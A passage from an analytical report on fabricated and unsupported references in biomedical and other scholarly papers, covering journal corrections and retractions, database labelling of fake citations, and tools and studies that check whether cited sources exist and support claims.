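| Resnik and Hosseini, on misconduct | Possible if the references function as data and nobody checked them | Not misconduct |
| PLOS, on misconduct | For the institution to decide | For the institution to decide |
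| arXiv, if the authors had submitted the paper there | One-year ban if the evidence is incontrovertible | One-year ban if the evidence is incontrovertible |

The surgical paper is the easy case, because even those who favour leniency would retract it. The journal does not need to know whether the fake references came from a paper mill, fraud or a chatbot before retracting. It should not accept 18 real references as replacements, because the authors cannot have based the text on sources they found afterwards. Publishers have already retracted work with fakes on this scale. Tay mentions Atallah's article on bowel surgery and a machine-learning book in which Springer Nature could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

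For the trial, correction seems better than retraction, provided the journal investigates first. It should look up the other 39 references, ask the authors how the fake one got in, and confirm that nothing in the trial's design or analysis depended on it. If more fakes turn up, or the authors cannot produce their data, the case for retraction becomes much stronger.

The correction should state that the cited work does not exist. Resnik and Hosseini warn against "stealth corrections", in which a journal changes a published paper without telling readers. Quietly replacing the reference would hide the error from anyone who had already copied it and from the authors' institution.

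The answer could change if a systematic review included the same fake among the studies it pooled. The review team would then have to explain where the fake study's numbers came from and repeat the analysis without them. If the team could not explain the numbers, or the main result changed, the journal should retract the review, even though only one reference was fake.

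## Checking published papers and labelling them in databases

A journal can correct or retract a paper only once its editors know about the fabricated reference, and even then they may not act for a long time. When the Lancet audit ended in February 2026, publishers had issued some kind of notice for only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers and had taken no action on the other 98.4%.

### How the team arrived at 98.4%

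Topaz's team looked for signs of publisher action in the Retraction Watch Database "and elsewhere", according to Retraction Watch, which does not name the other sources.

The database covers retractions very well but corrections only patchily. In May 2026 Retraction Watch added a warning to its user guide that it does not try to include all corrections or expressions of concern (notices that a journal has doubts about a paper). It enters them mainly when they relate to an existing retraction, one of its own articles or a high-profile study. If the team relied mostly on this database, it could have counted a journal that had properly corrected a fake reference as having done nothing.

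This probably makes little difference. The true figure would be 90% only if the team had missed about 236 corrections and other notices.

The age of the papers matters more. If PubMed Central added roughly the same number of papers each year, about three-quarters of the affected ones came out in 2025 or early 2026. That left many publishers only a few months to act, and they may not have known about the fake references. The 98.4% figure is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone was checking published papers, but weaker evidence that publishers ignore fake references once they hear of them.

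### Whether publishers have acted since

Nobody seems to have published a newer count. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), which appeared after the audit, Topaz said that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected. Topaz was almost certainly repeating the February figure, which is identical.

It is also unclear whether the team gave publishers its list of affected papers. Press accounts of the audit don't mention it. The team's website reports that one publisher had over fourteen times the fabrication rate of the most selective journals, but doesn't name the publishers with the highest rates. Topaz told Retraction Watch that comparing publishers would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each has in PubMed.

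That is a fair reason not to publish a ranking, but the team should still send each publisher a private list of its own flagged papers. The publisher could then check them without embarrassing anyone over the roughly 9% of flags that are probably wrong. If the team has not done this, any publisher that wants to correct its journals has to repeat the audit.

At least one of the affected papers is easy to find because the Lancet letter cites it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report complained that the letter had given a bad paper its first citation.

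### Two Springer Nature papers

The article on mental health after bowel surgery, in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist, appeared in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. The librarian Jessica Waite reported it to Springer Nature. In March 2026 a spokesman told Retraction Watch that the publisher had learned of the concerns earlier that year and was looking into them. Marie Atallah, the author, proposed to change only the references. One reader asked how the paper's claims could still be supported if only the sources had changed. The journal has since retracted the article, according to Tay.

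The second paper appeared in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* in November 2025. It criticised PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, as open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". Retraction Watch reports that PubPeer users soon found repetitive language in the paper, five references that did not appear to exist, and three with wrong DOIs or links. One of the invented works was a *Nature* article credited to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch mentioned the fake citation in the headline of its weekly round-up on 22 November. As of 4 November 2026, the journal had not updated the paper.

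Better screening would not have helped in the DARU case, because the evidence was public within weeks and anyone could have confirmed in a few minutes that the *Nature* article did not exist. Springer Nature says it withdraws submissions with fabricated references, but such references can apparently stay in a published paper for a year.

A journal that needs time to investigate could publish an expression of concern in the meantime. A reader of the report on Atallah's article asked why Springer Nature had not done at least that. An expression of concern would be a sensible default whenever a journal has confirmed that a reference is fake but has not decided what to do about the paper.

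When an editor's own papers are under investigation, someone else has to handle the case. In November 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a publisher was investigating fake references in papers by the editor in chief of a sports journal.

### Telling scholars that someone has falsely cited them

The editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* did more than most editors do about false citations. According to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), an article in the journal had falsely cited six scholars. On 31 March the editor emailed one of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to apologise and say that the journal had retracted the article. Richardson said the editor had told all the scholars the false citations could have harmed. She suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

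Contacting the people named in a doubtful reference takes very little effort, since most academics have a public email address. It would also be useful before an editor makes a decision, because the supposed author is best placed to say whether the paper exists. An editor who is unsure about a reference could ask both the author who cited it and the person cited.

### What retroactive screening would involve

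Academics have done most of the known screening of published papers. *HalluCitation Matters* covered every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study. *Testing Our Foundations* found most of its 30 hallucinated references in the proceedings of one computing education conference, SIGCSE TS 2026, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

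In some ways a published paper is easier to check than a manuscript. The reference list is usually available in a structured format, so the software does not have to extract it from a PDF. Many publishers also register their reference lists with Crossref, where anyone can read them even if the paper is behind a paywall. This let the commenter who searched for "Doe J" and "Smith J" examine a 2025 article in *Applied Materials Today* that was outside the audit's scope.

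However, the reference list registered with Crossref does not always match the one in the published article. Crossref's *Finding sneaked references in the scholarly literature* describes a member whose articles had such mismatches. Anyone who finds a fake reference in Crossref's data should therefore check the article's own reference list before accusing its authors.

The time needed to screen published papers depends heavily on how thorough the screening is. One person spending five minutes on each reference could check all 4,046 from the audit by hand in about 340 hours.

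Dealing with the affected papers would take longer. Someone has to write to the authors, wait for replies, check the other references and publish a notice. If that took five hours per paper, the 2,810 papers would need about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. This seems manageable if the work is divided among all the publishers involved.

The 28.5 million references that the audit excluded, which probably include most of the fakes, would take the most work to check. A tool that wrongly flagged 3.7% of them, as HALLMARK's cascade did with machine learning references, would produce about a million false flags and 88,000 hours of checking. Publishers would need much stricter filters or a shorter list of papers to check.

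Checking could sensibly start with the papers that the audit identified, then move on to review articles and papers that guidelines cite. Background references in papers that few people have read can be checked later.

### How a retraction reaches a reader

Integrity metadata could spread much as news of retractions already does. When a journal retracts a paper, it should publish a notice and report the change to Crossref and PubMed. Other databases and programs copy the information, so readers can see the warning without visiting the journal's website.

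Retraction Watch compiles its own list of retractions, and Crossref has added them to its API, the service through which other software requests Crossref's records. A program can therefore find a retraction through Crossref even if the publisher never registered it there.

Researchers can also get warnings about retracted papers they have already saved. The library of Hamburg University of Technology (TUB, 2026) explains that Zotero, a free reference manager, has compared its users' collections with the Retraction Watch Database since 2019. Zotero marks any retracted paper and gives the reason for the retraction.

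A note about fabricated references could follow the same path:

| Where | What happens with a retraction | What a note about a fabricated reference would need |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Publishes a notice and reports it | Someone to confirm the fake and record which reference it is |
| Crossref | Passes on notices from publishers and Retraction Watch | A standard way to record the problem |
| PubMed | Labels the paper as retracted and links to the notice | A new label that users can search for |
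| OpenAlex | Marks the work as retracted | A matching field, filled from Crossref or PubMed |
| Reader's software | Shows a warning beside the paper | An instruction to display the note |

For the hypothetical hip-fracture trial with one invented reference in its introduction, the note on the record might read, "Reference 17: no such work found. Confirmed by the journal, 3 June 2026. Correction published." A systematic reviewer who found the trial in PubMed would see the note when downloading the search results, and would probably still include the trial after confirming that reference 17 had no bearing on its design or results.

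Journals can already register an ordinary correction, but software can't identify the error from its label. A reviewer could not use the label to separate papers with invented references from those with a misspelt author name.

A note about an invented reference has to be attached to the citing paper's record, because the invented work has no record of its own in Crossref or PubMed. A reference manager therefore will not warn someone who copies the reference into a new manuscript. A public list of confirmed fakes would help to catch such copies, but it would miss newly invented references.

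Labels need to be accurate because any mistakes in them will spread automatically too. Attaching a note to every reference the audit flagged would wrongly label about 360 genuine ones. A person should therefore confirm that a reference is fake before it is labelled, and the record should show who confirmed it and when. Databases also need a way to withdraw a note, as Retraction Watch's database has for expressions of concern.

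### Where the warnings get lost

The system for retractions has many gaps, and integrity metadata would have them too. Inera, which makes the reference-editing software Edifix, describes several in *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database*. Many publishers do not report retractions to PubMed or Crossref. Some don't use Crossmark, Crossref's system for showing readers whether a paper has changed, and some references have no identifier for looking up the cited paper. In April 2023, Inera responded by also checking the Retraction Watch Database and looking for titles that publishers had changed to announce a retraction.

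A retraction recorded in one database can also be missing from another. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a user on Zotero's forum described a paper that its publisher and Crossref marked as retracted but Zotero did not. Crossref's record dated the retraction to 1 December 2025. The user suspected that Zotero relied only on the Retraction Watch data, which still lacked the paper after an update on 30 March 2026, nearly four months later.

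These failures involve retractions, which are the most serious notices a journal issues and have had established channels for years. A note about one bad reference would probably be handled worse at first, because publishers that don't report retractions are unlikely to report a nonexistent reference.

That is a good reason to also accept notes from outside the publisher, as Crossref does with retractions. Otherwise a paper like the one in DARU would carry no warning until the journal added one.

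### No separate category yet

By December 2026, neither PubMed nor Crossref appears to have adopted a label for fabricated references, and the Retraction Watch Database does not seem to have a separate category for them.

The Retraction Watch Database records one or more reasons for each notice. As of September 2026, Retraction Watch placed fabricated references under "Concerns/Issues about Referencing/Attributions", which covers any dispute about references, including reference stacking and citing work that has itself received a correction. Readers therefore can't count fabricated references from that label alone.

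The database has a separate label for papers that cite retracted work, but none for papers that cite studies that do not exist.

Another reason covers computer-generated content, including text from ChatGPT. Searching for notices with both reasons would find some of the relevant papers, but it would miss fake references that people invented themselves. It would also pick up papers with AI-written text and an unrelated problem in their references.

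Adding a category looks feasible. According to the database's change log, Retraction Watch added "Paper Mill" in February 2021 and, because the language of notices had changed, a category for concerns about methods in November 2025. But in 2020 it decided against a category for citing retracted work because there were too few cases. The same could happen here if publishers have acted on only about 45 of the papers in the audit. Without a category, it is hard to see whether publishers are acting.

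Corrections are a bigger problem. Retraction Watch uses the same list of reasons for corrections as for retractions, so a new category could cover both, but its database includes only some corrections. If journals correct papers with only one or two fake references instead of retracting them, the category will leave out most cases unless Retraction Watch starts collecting corrections systematically.

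### Why reviews come first

The audit found a higher rate in review articles (16.7 per 10,000) than in other papers (10.6 per 10,000). Longer reference lists may explain the difference, but there are other reasons to check reviews first.

The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* notes that a fake reference is more likely to undermine the conclusions of a review, and that reviews are often the basis for guidelines. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane shares the concern, and told Retraction Watch that "biased, unsystematic AI slop" would be a serious step backwards for the literature.

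The term "review article" covers both narrative and systematic reviews. In a narrative review, an expert summarises a subject and chooses what to cite, and an invented reference can support any sentence. In a systematic review, the reviewers extract results from a set of included studies. A fake reference is much less likely to get into that set, because there is no paper to extract results from, but it could still appear in the introduction or discussion.

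A systematic review can also include a real study that cites fake references, but this affects the review only if the study's results depended on those references.

### Fakes in systematic reviews and guidelines

Topaz says that fabricated references have already reached systematic reviews. They include some of the 18 in the cancer-journal paper, according to the release from Columbia Nursing. He also told MedPage Today that further analysis was finding fabricated citations in clinical guidelines, and called this "the most alarming piece".

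Topaz is probably right that some guidelines contain fake references, given how common they have become in the papers that guideline authors read. But no one has yet published figures on how many guidelines are affected, and it is not known whether the fakes support any recommendations or appear only in background paragraphs.

Research on other unreliable papers suggests that guideline committees do not filter them out. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a fake research network used to sell authorship. Guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cited these papers. An invented reference should be easier to catch, provided that someone tries to open it, because there is no paper to find.

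Retracted papers are easier to trace than papers with fabricated references because they carry a label that software can match against a guideline's reference list. This allowed Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, to identify retracted papers cited in guidelines from 1991 to 2025, including citations made after the retraction. A similar study of papers with fabricated references would first have to find the fabricated references, which is perhaps the best practical argument for integrity metadata.

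Until such labels exist, people who write reviews and guidelines can run their own checks. They can start with their own reference list, which should take little time because they ought to have a copy of every work they cite. They could then check the reference lists of the studies they include. Twenty studies with 40 references each would have 800 references in total. Based on its false positive rates in testing, HALLMARK's cascade would wrongly flag about 30 of these if medical references were as tidy as machine learning ones, and about 150 at its rate for biomedical references. At five minutes per flag, the work would take between two and a half and 13 hours, a small addition to a project that usually lasts many months.

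## Checking whether a real source supports the claim

An existence check never opens the cited works, so it lets unsupported citations through.

*Case study in major quotation errors* documents an extreme example, a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa Scale (NOS), a checklist that reviewers use to rate the quality of studies. Of 100 randomly sampled papers that cited the commentary, 96 were systematic reviews. All but two of those reviews presented it as supporting the use of the scale, and most of their authors had apparently not read it.

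### Hosseini's "bigger and more important problem"

Mohammad Hosseini considers AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete a bigger problem than invented references. He told Retraction Watch that "we are far from being able to even detect" these flawed citations.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that compared about 32,000 citations in medical texts with the works cited. They estimated that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, meaning the source did not support the claim at all. Most of the other errors were smaller, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, or citing a review for somebody else's finding.

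Authors cited each reference 1.56 times on average, so a paper with 40 references would contain about 62 citations, five of them wholly unsupported. Nine such papers would contain about one fabricated reference in total at Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27%. Error rates varied a lot between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could find a rate of major errors from 2% to 26%. Even at 2%, unsupported citations would outnumber fabricated references by more than ten to one.

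In an earlier study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the paper's message and only 5% to be negligible.

But Hosseini was describing citations generated by AI, and the citations in these studies date from 1984 to 2022. The error rate barely changed over that time, so most of the problem is older than chatbots. The current rate could be higher or lower. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

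Readers can easily confuse these figures with rates of reference errors, such as wrong years and misspelt names. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the rate of quotation errors at 25.4%, and the Lancet letter's "one in four", which CIDRAP quotes, may well come from that estimate or a similar one. If so, it describes misused sources, and an editor should not use it to predict how many flags a database lookup will raise.

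The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% does not mean that authors have become more careful. Many older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite one reference several times. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, got a lower rate by dividing by the number of quotations instead. Baethge and Jergas got 17.0% when they recalculated their 2015 result in a similar way.

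Bias and incompleteness, the other faults Hosseini mentions, are harder to measure. An author can describe every source correctly and still leave out the studies that disagree, and comparing each claim with its source will not reveal the omission.

### Existence, relevance and support

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes six ways a source can relate to a claim. The table applies them to the hypothetical study by Okafor and Lind, supposing it found that patients who walked early after hip-fracture repair went home two days sooner.

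| Relation to the source | Claim in the manuscript | Would the source look irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Many teenagers lack vitamin D | Yes |
| Peripheral | Early walking lowers the death rate after hip-fracture repair | No |
| Misreported | Patients who walked early went home four days sooner | No |
| Contradicted | Early walking lengthens the hospital stay | No |
| Partially supported | Early walking shortens the hospital stay after any operation | No |
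| Accurate | Patients who walked early went home two days sooner | No |

An existence check would pass all six. A relevance check would probably catch only the first, because the other claims are about walking after surgery.

Springer Nature has used a tool to check the relevance of references since April 2025. According to its press release, *New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature’s growing portfolio* (2025), the tool assesses each reference in submissions to almost all of the company's journals and books. If it finds several irrelevant references, it flags the submission to the research integrity group, whose staff check the manuscript by hand and decide whether to withdraw it.

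The tool is meant to find fake papers, not to correct individual citations. This makes sense because a genuine author might cite one odd paper but is unlikely to cite ten. The release mentions several rounds of testing but gives no error rates.

A reference's relevance is also a poor test of whether it exists. The invented "Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair" would look relevant in a manuscript about hip fractures.

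### How RefVerifier compares a claim with its source

To find the other errors in the table, somebody or something has to read the source. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *Ref Verifier*, describe a prototype that does this for peer reviewers. It works through a manuscript as follows:

1. It finds each sentence with a citation and works out which part of the sentence belongs to which source. In "early walking shortens hospital stays [17] and lowers the death rate [18]", it would check only the first half against reference 17. It also notes cautious wording such as "may", so that it can judge tentative claims less strictly.
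2. It looks up the reference in three databases to confirm that the work exists, then searches for a free copy of the full text. If it finds a PDF, it compares the title with the reference in case it has the wrong paper.
3. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, reads the cited paper and picks out the passages that bear on the claim.
4. The model gives one of four verdicts (supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information) and a short explanation.

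The reviewer sees the manuscript with its citations highlighted. Clicking a citation shows the verdict, and clicking the evidence opens the cited paper at the relevant passage. This may be the tool's most useful feature, because a reviewer can judge a passage in a minute but might need half an hour to find it. A typical manuscript took about 11 minutes to process, most of it spent finding and downloading papers.

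### How well the harder check works

RefVerifier can only check papers it can open. In a test on 992 references, it found the full text for 86% of those in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the papers it failed to get had no free copy.

At that rate, it could read about 14 of the 40 references in a medical manuscript. If five of the citations were wholly unsupported, it would have the text for only one or two of them.

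Paywalls also cause false alarms. Some publishers show the first pages of an article for free, and RefVerifier sometimes labeled a claim "not supported" after checking only those pages. It should have reported that it could not get the full paper.

When the tool does have the paper, finding the right passage is much harder in a full article than in an abstract. The search succeeded for 68% of claims in a test on full biomedical papers and 98% in a test on abstracts.

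On eight real manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdicts matched those of a single human annotator 71% of the time. This is weak evidence of how many bad citations it would catch, because most of the claims were well supported, and a tool that approved everything might have scored as high. In most of the disagreements, the annotator judged the claim supported and the tool judged it only partially supported, which an editor would see as a false flag.

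In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu report that their best method, which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught 113 of 220 erroneous citations, or 51%. They then ran it on 2,898 citations of highly cited papers, and it flagged 34%.

They take this as confirmation that such errors are common, but many of the flags must be wrong if Baethge and Jergas are roughly right. If 16.9% of the citations were erroneous and the method caught half of them, correct flags would account for only about 9 of the 34 percentage points. (Authors may misuse famous papers more often than others, which would make the method look better.)

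Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, reached 69% accuracy on a set of biomedical citations. The newer gpt-5.6-terra reached only 72% on a sample from what appears to be the same set, even when Mocan and colleagues gave it the right passages. The comparison is rough because the samples and scoring differed.

The labels may be part of the reason. When people judged the accuracy of the citations in that set, their agreement was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model can score very well against labels that people dispute. Agreement averaged 0.73 in the seven studies in Baethge and Jergas's review that reported it, so people can agree more closely, perhaps when they have clearer definitions of an error.

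Hosseini's pessimism about detection therefore seems slightly too strong. Software can find some unsupported citations and direct a reviewer to the evidence. But unlike an existence check, it is not accurate enough to screen every submission to a medical journal.

### Who should check, and which claims

*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the editorial office check existence and bibliographic details at submission, largely with software, and that editors and peer reviewers judge whether the sources support the claims. They would start with the claims that matter most to patients, such as those about who should get a transplant. For each claim, the reviewer would ask whether the source studied the same kind of patients, treatment and outcome, and whether its result is as strong as the manuscript says. Nobody has yet tested this workflow at a journal.

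Spot checks are more useful for finding unsupported citations than fabricated references because unsupported citations are much more common. If 8% of citations are wholly unsupported, ten chosen at random will include at least one 57% of the time.

Authors have an advantage over journals because they should already have the papers they cite. *Agent Skill* (Turner, 2026) describes a free checker for authors that can read a folder of their own PDFs, which avoids paywalls. Turner ran it on an early draft and found that he had cited a pair of authors' paper on combining teaching with research when he should have cited their paper on collaboration.

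### Research tools that search before they write

Specialised academic search tools largely solve the problem of invented references. Tay checked 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind. All 100 works existed, though some of the references had minor errors. These tools retrieve real papers, label each one and have a language model write an answer that cites them by label. Ordinary code then rejects any label that doesn't match a retrieved paper.

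General-purpose systems with search are less dependable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite are fabricated. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested tools on cardiology and found that none invented a reference when asked for up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh reference.

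Neither kind of system can guarantee that a real source supports the sentence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 real citations that AI agents had given in answers to biomedical research questions. One AI judge rated 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it and 16% as not supporting it. A second judge rated 11% as not supporting it. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers. The 16% and 11% rates are somewhat higher than the 8.0% for major errors in medical texts, but the methods differ too much to conclude that the agents cite worse than people do.

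*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the three properties separately on web pages cited by 14 models. For GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the facts in the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support, with 77%. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, its support score fell from 79% to 17%.

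These scores may be too low, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. But these choices would not easily explain why the score fell so far with more searching.

A likelier reason is that models lose track of which source a fact came from when they combine many. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three systems in which several AI agents share the work of searching and writing. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, in as few as 0.9% of sentences in one system. An agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences. Citations improved modestly when the final writer received the original snippets instead of another agent's notes and was told not to use uncited information.

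### Replacing a fake with any real paper

Arandjelović fears that when journals check that references exist, authors may simply edit the list until it passes. When a journal returns a manuscript because of a fake reference, the quickest fix is to search for a few words from the fake title and insert the first real paper that comes up.

The evidence on how often real sources fail to support the claims they are cited for is indirect. Marie Atallah's final list of sources for her bowel surgery article may be an example, since she proposed to change only the references, but the new sources may have supported the text.

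Authors who ask a chatbot for the replacement may get a real paper that passes an existence check but contradicts their claim. In *MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI answers about magnetic materials, 17% of the real papers the model cited without search had abstracts that contradicted the claim. With search, the figure was 5% to 7%.

Replacing a fabricated reference with a real paper that does not support the claim makes the error harder to notice. A reader who finds that the paper exists and covers the right subject may not read far enough to see the problem.

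This is a reason to check the replacements as well as look for fakes. A journal could ask the author to send the passage that supports the claim along with each new reference, and an editor could then read it in context. Most affected papers have only one or two fakes, so this would usually take a few minutes.
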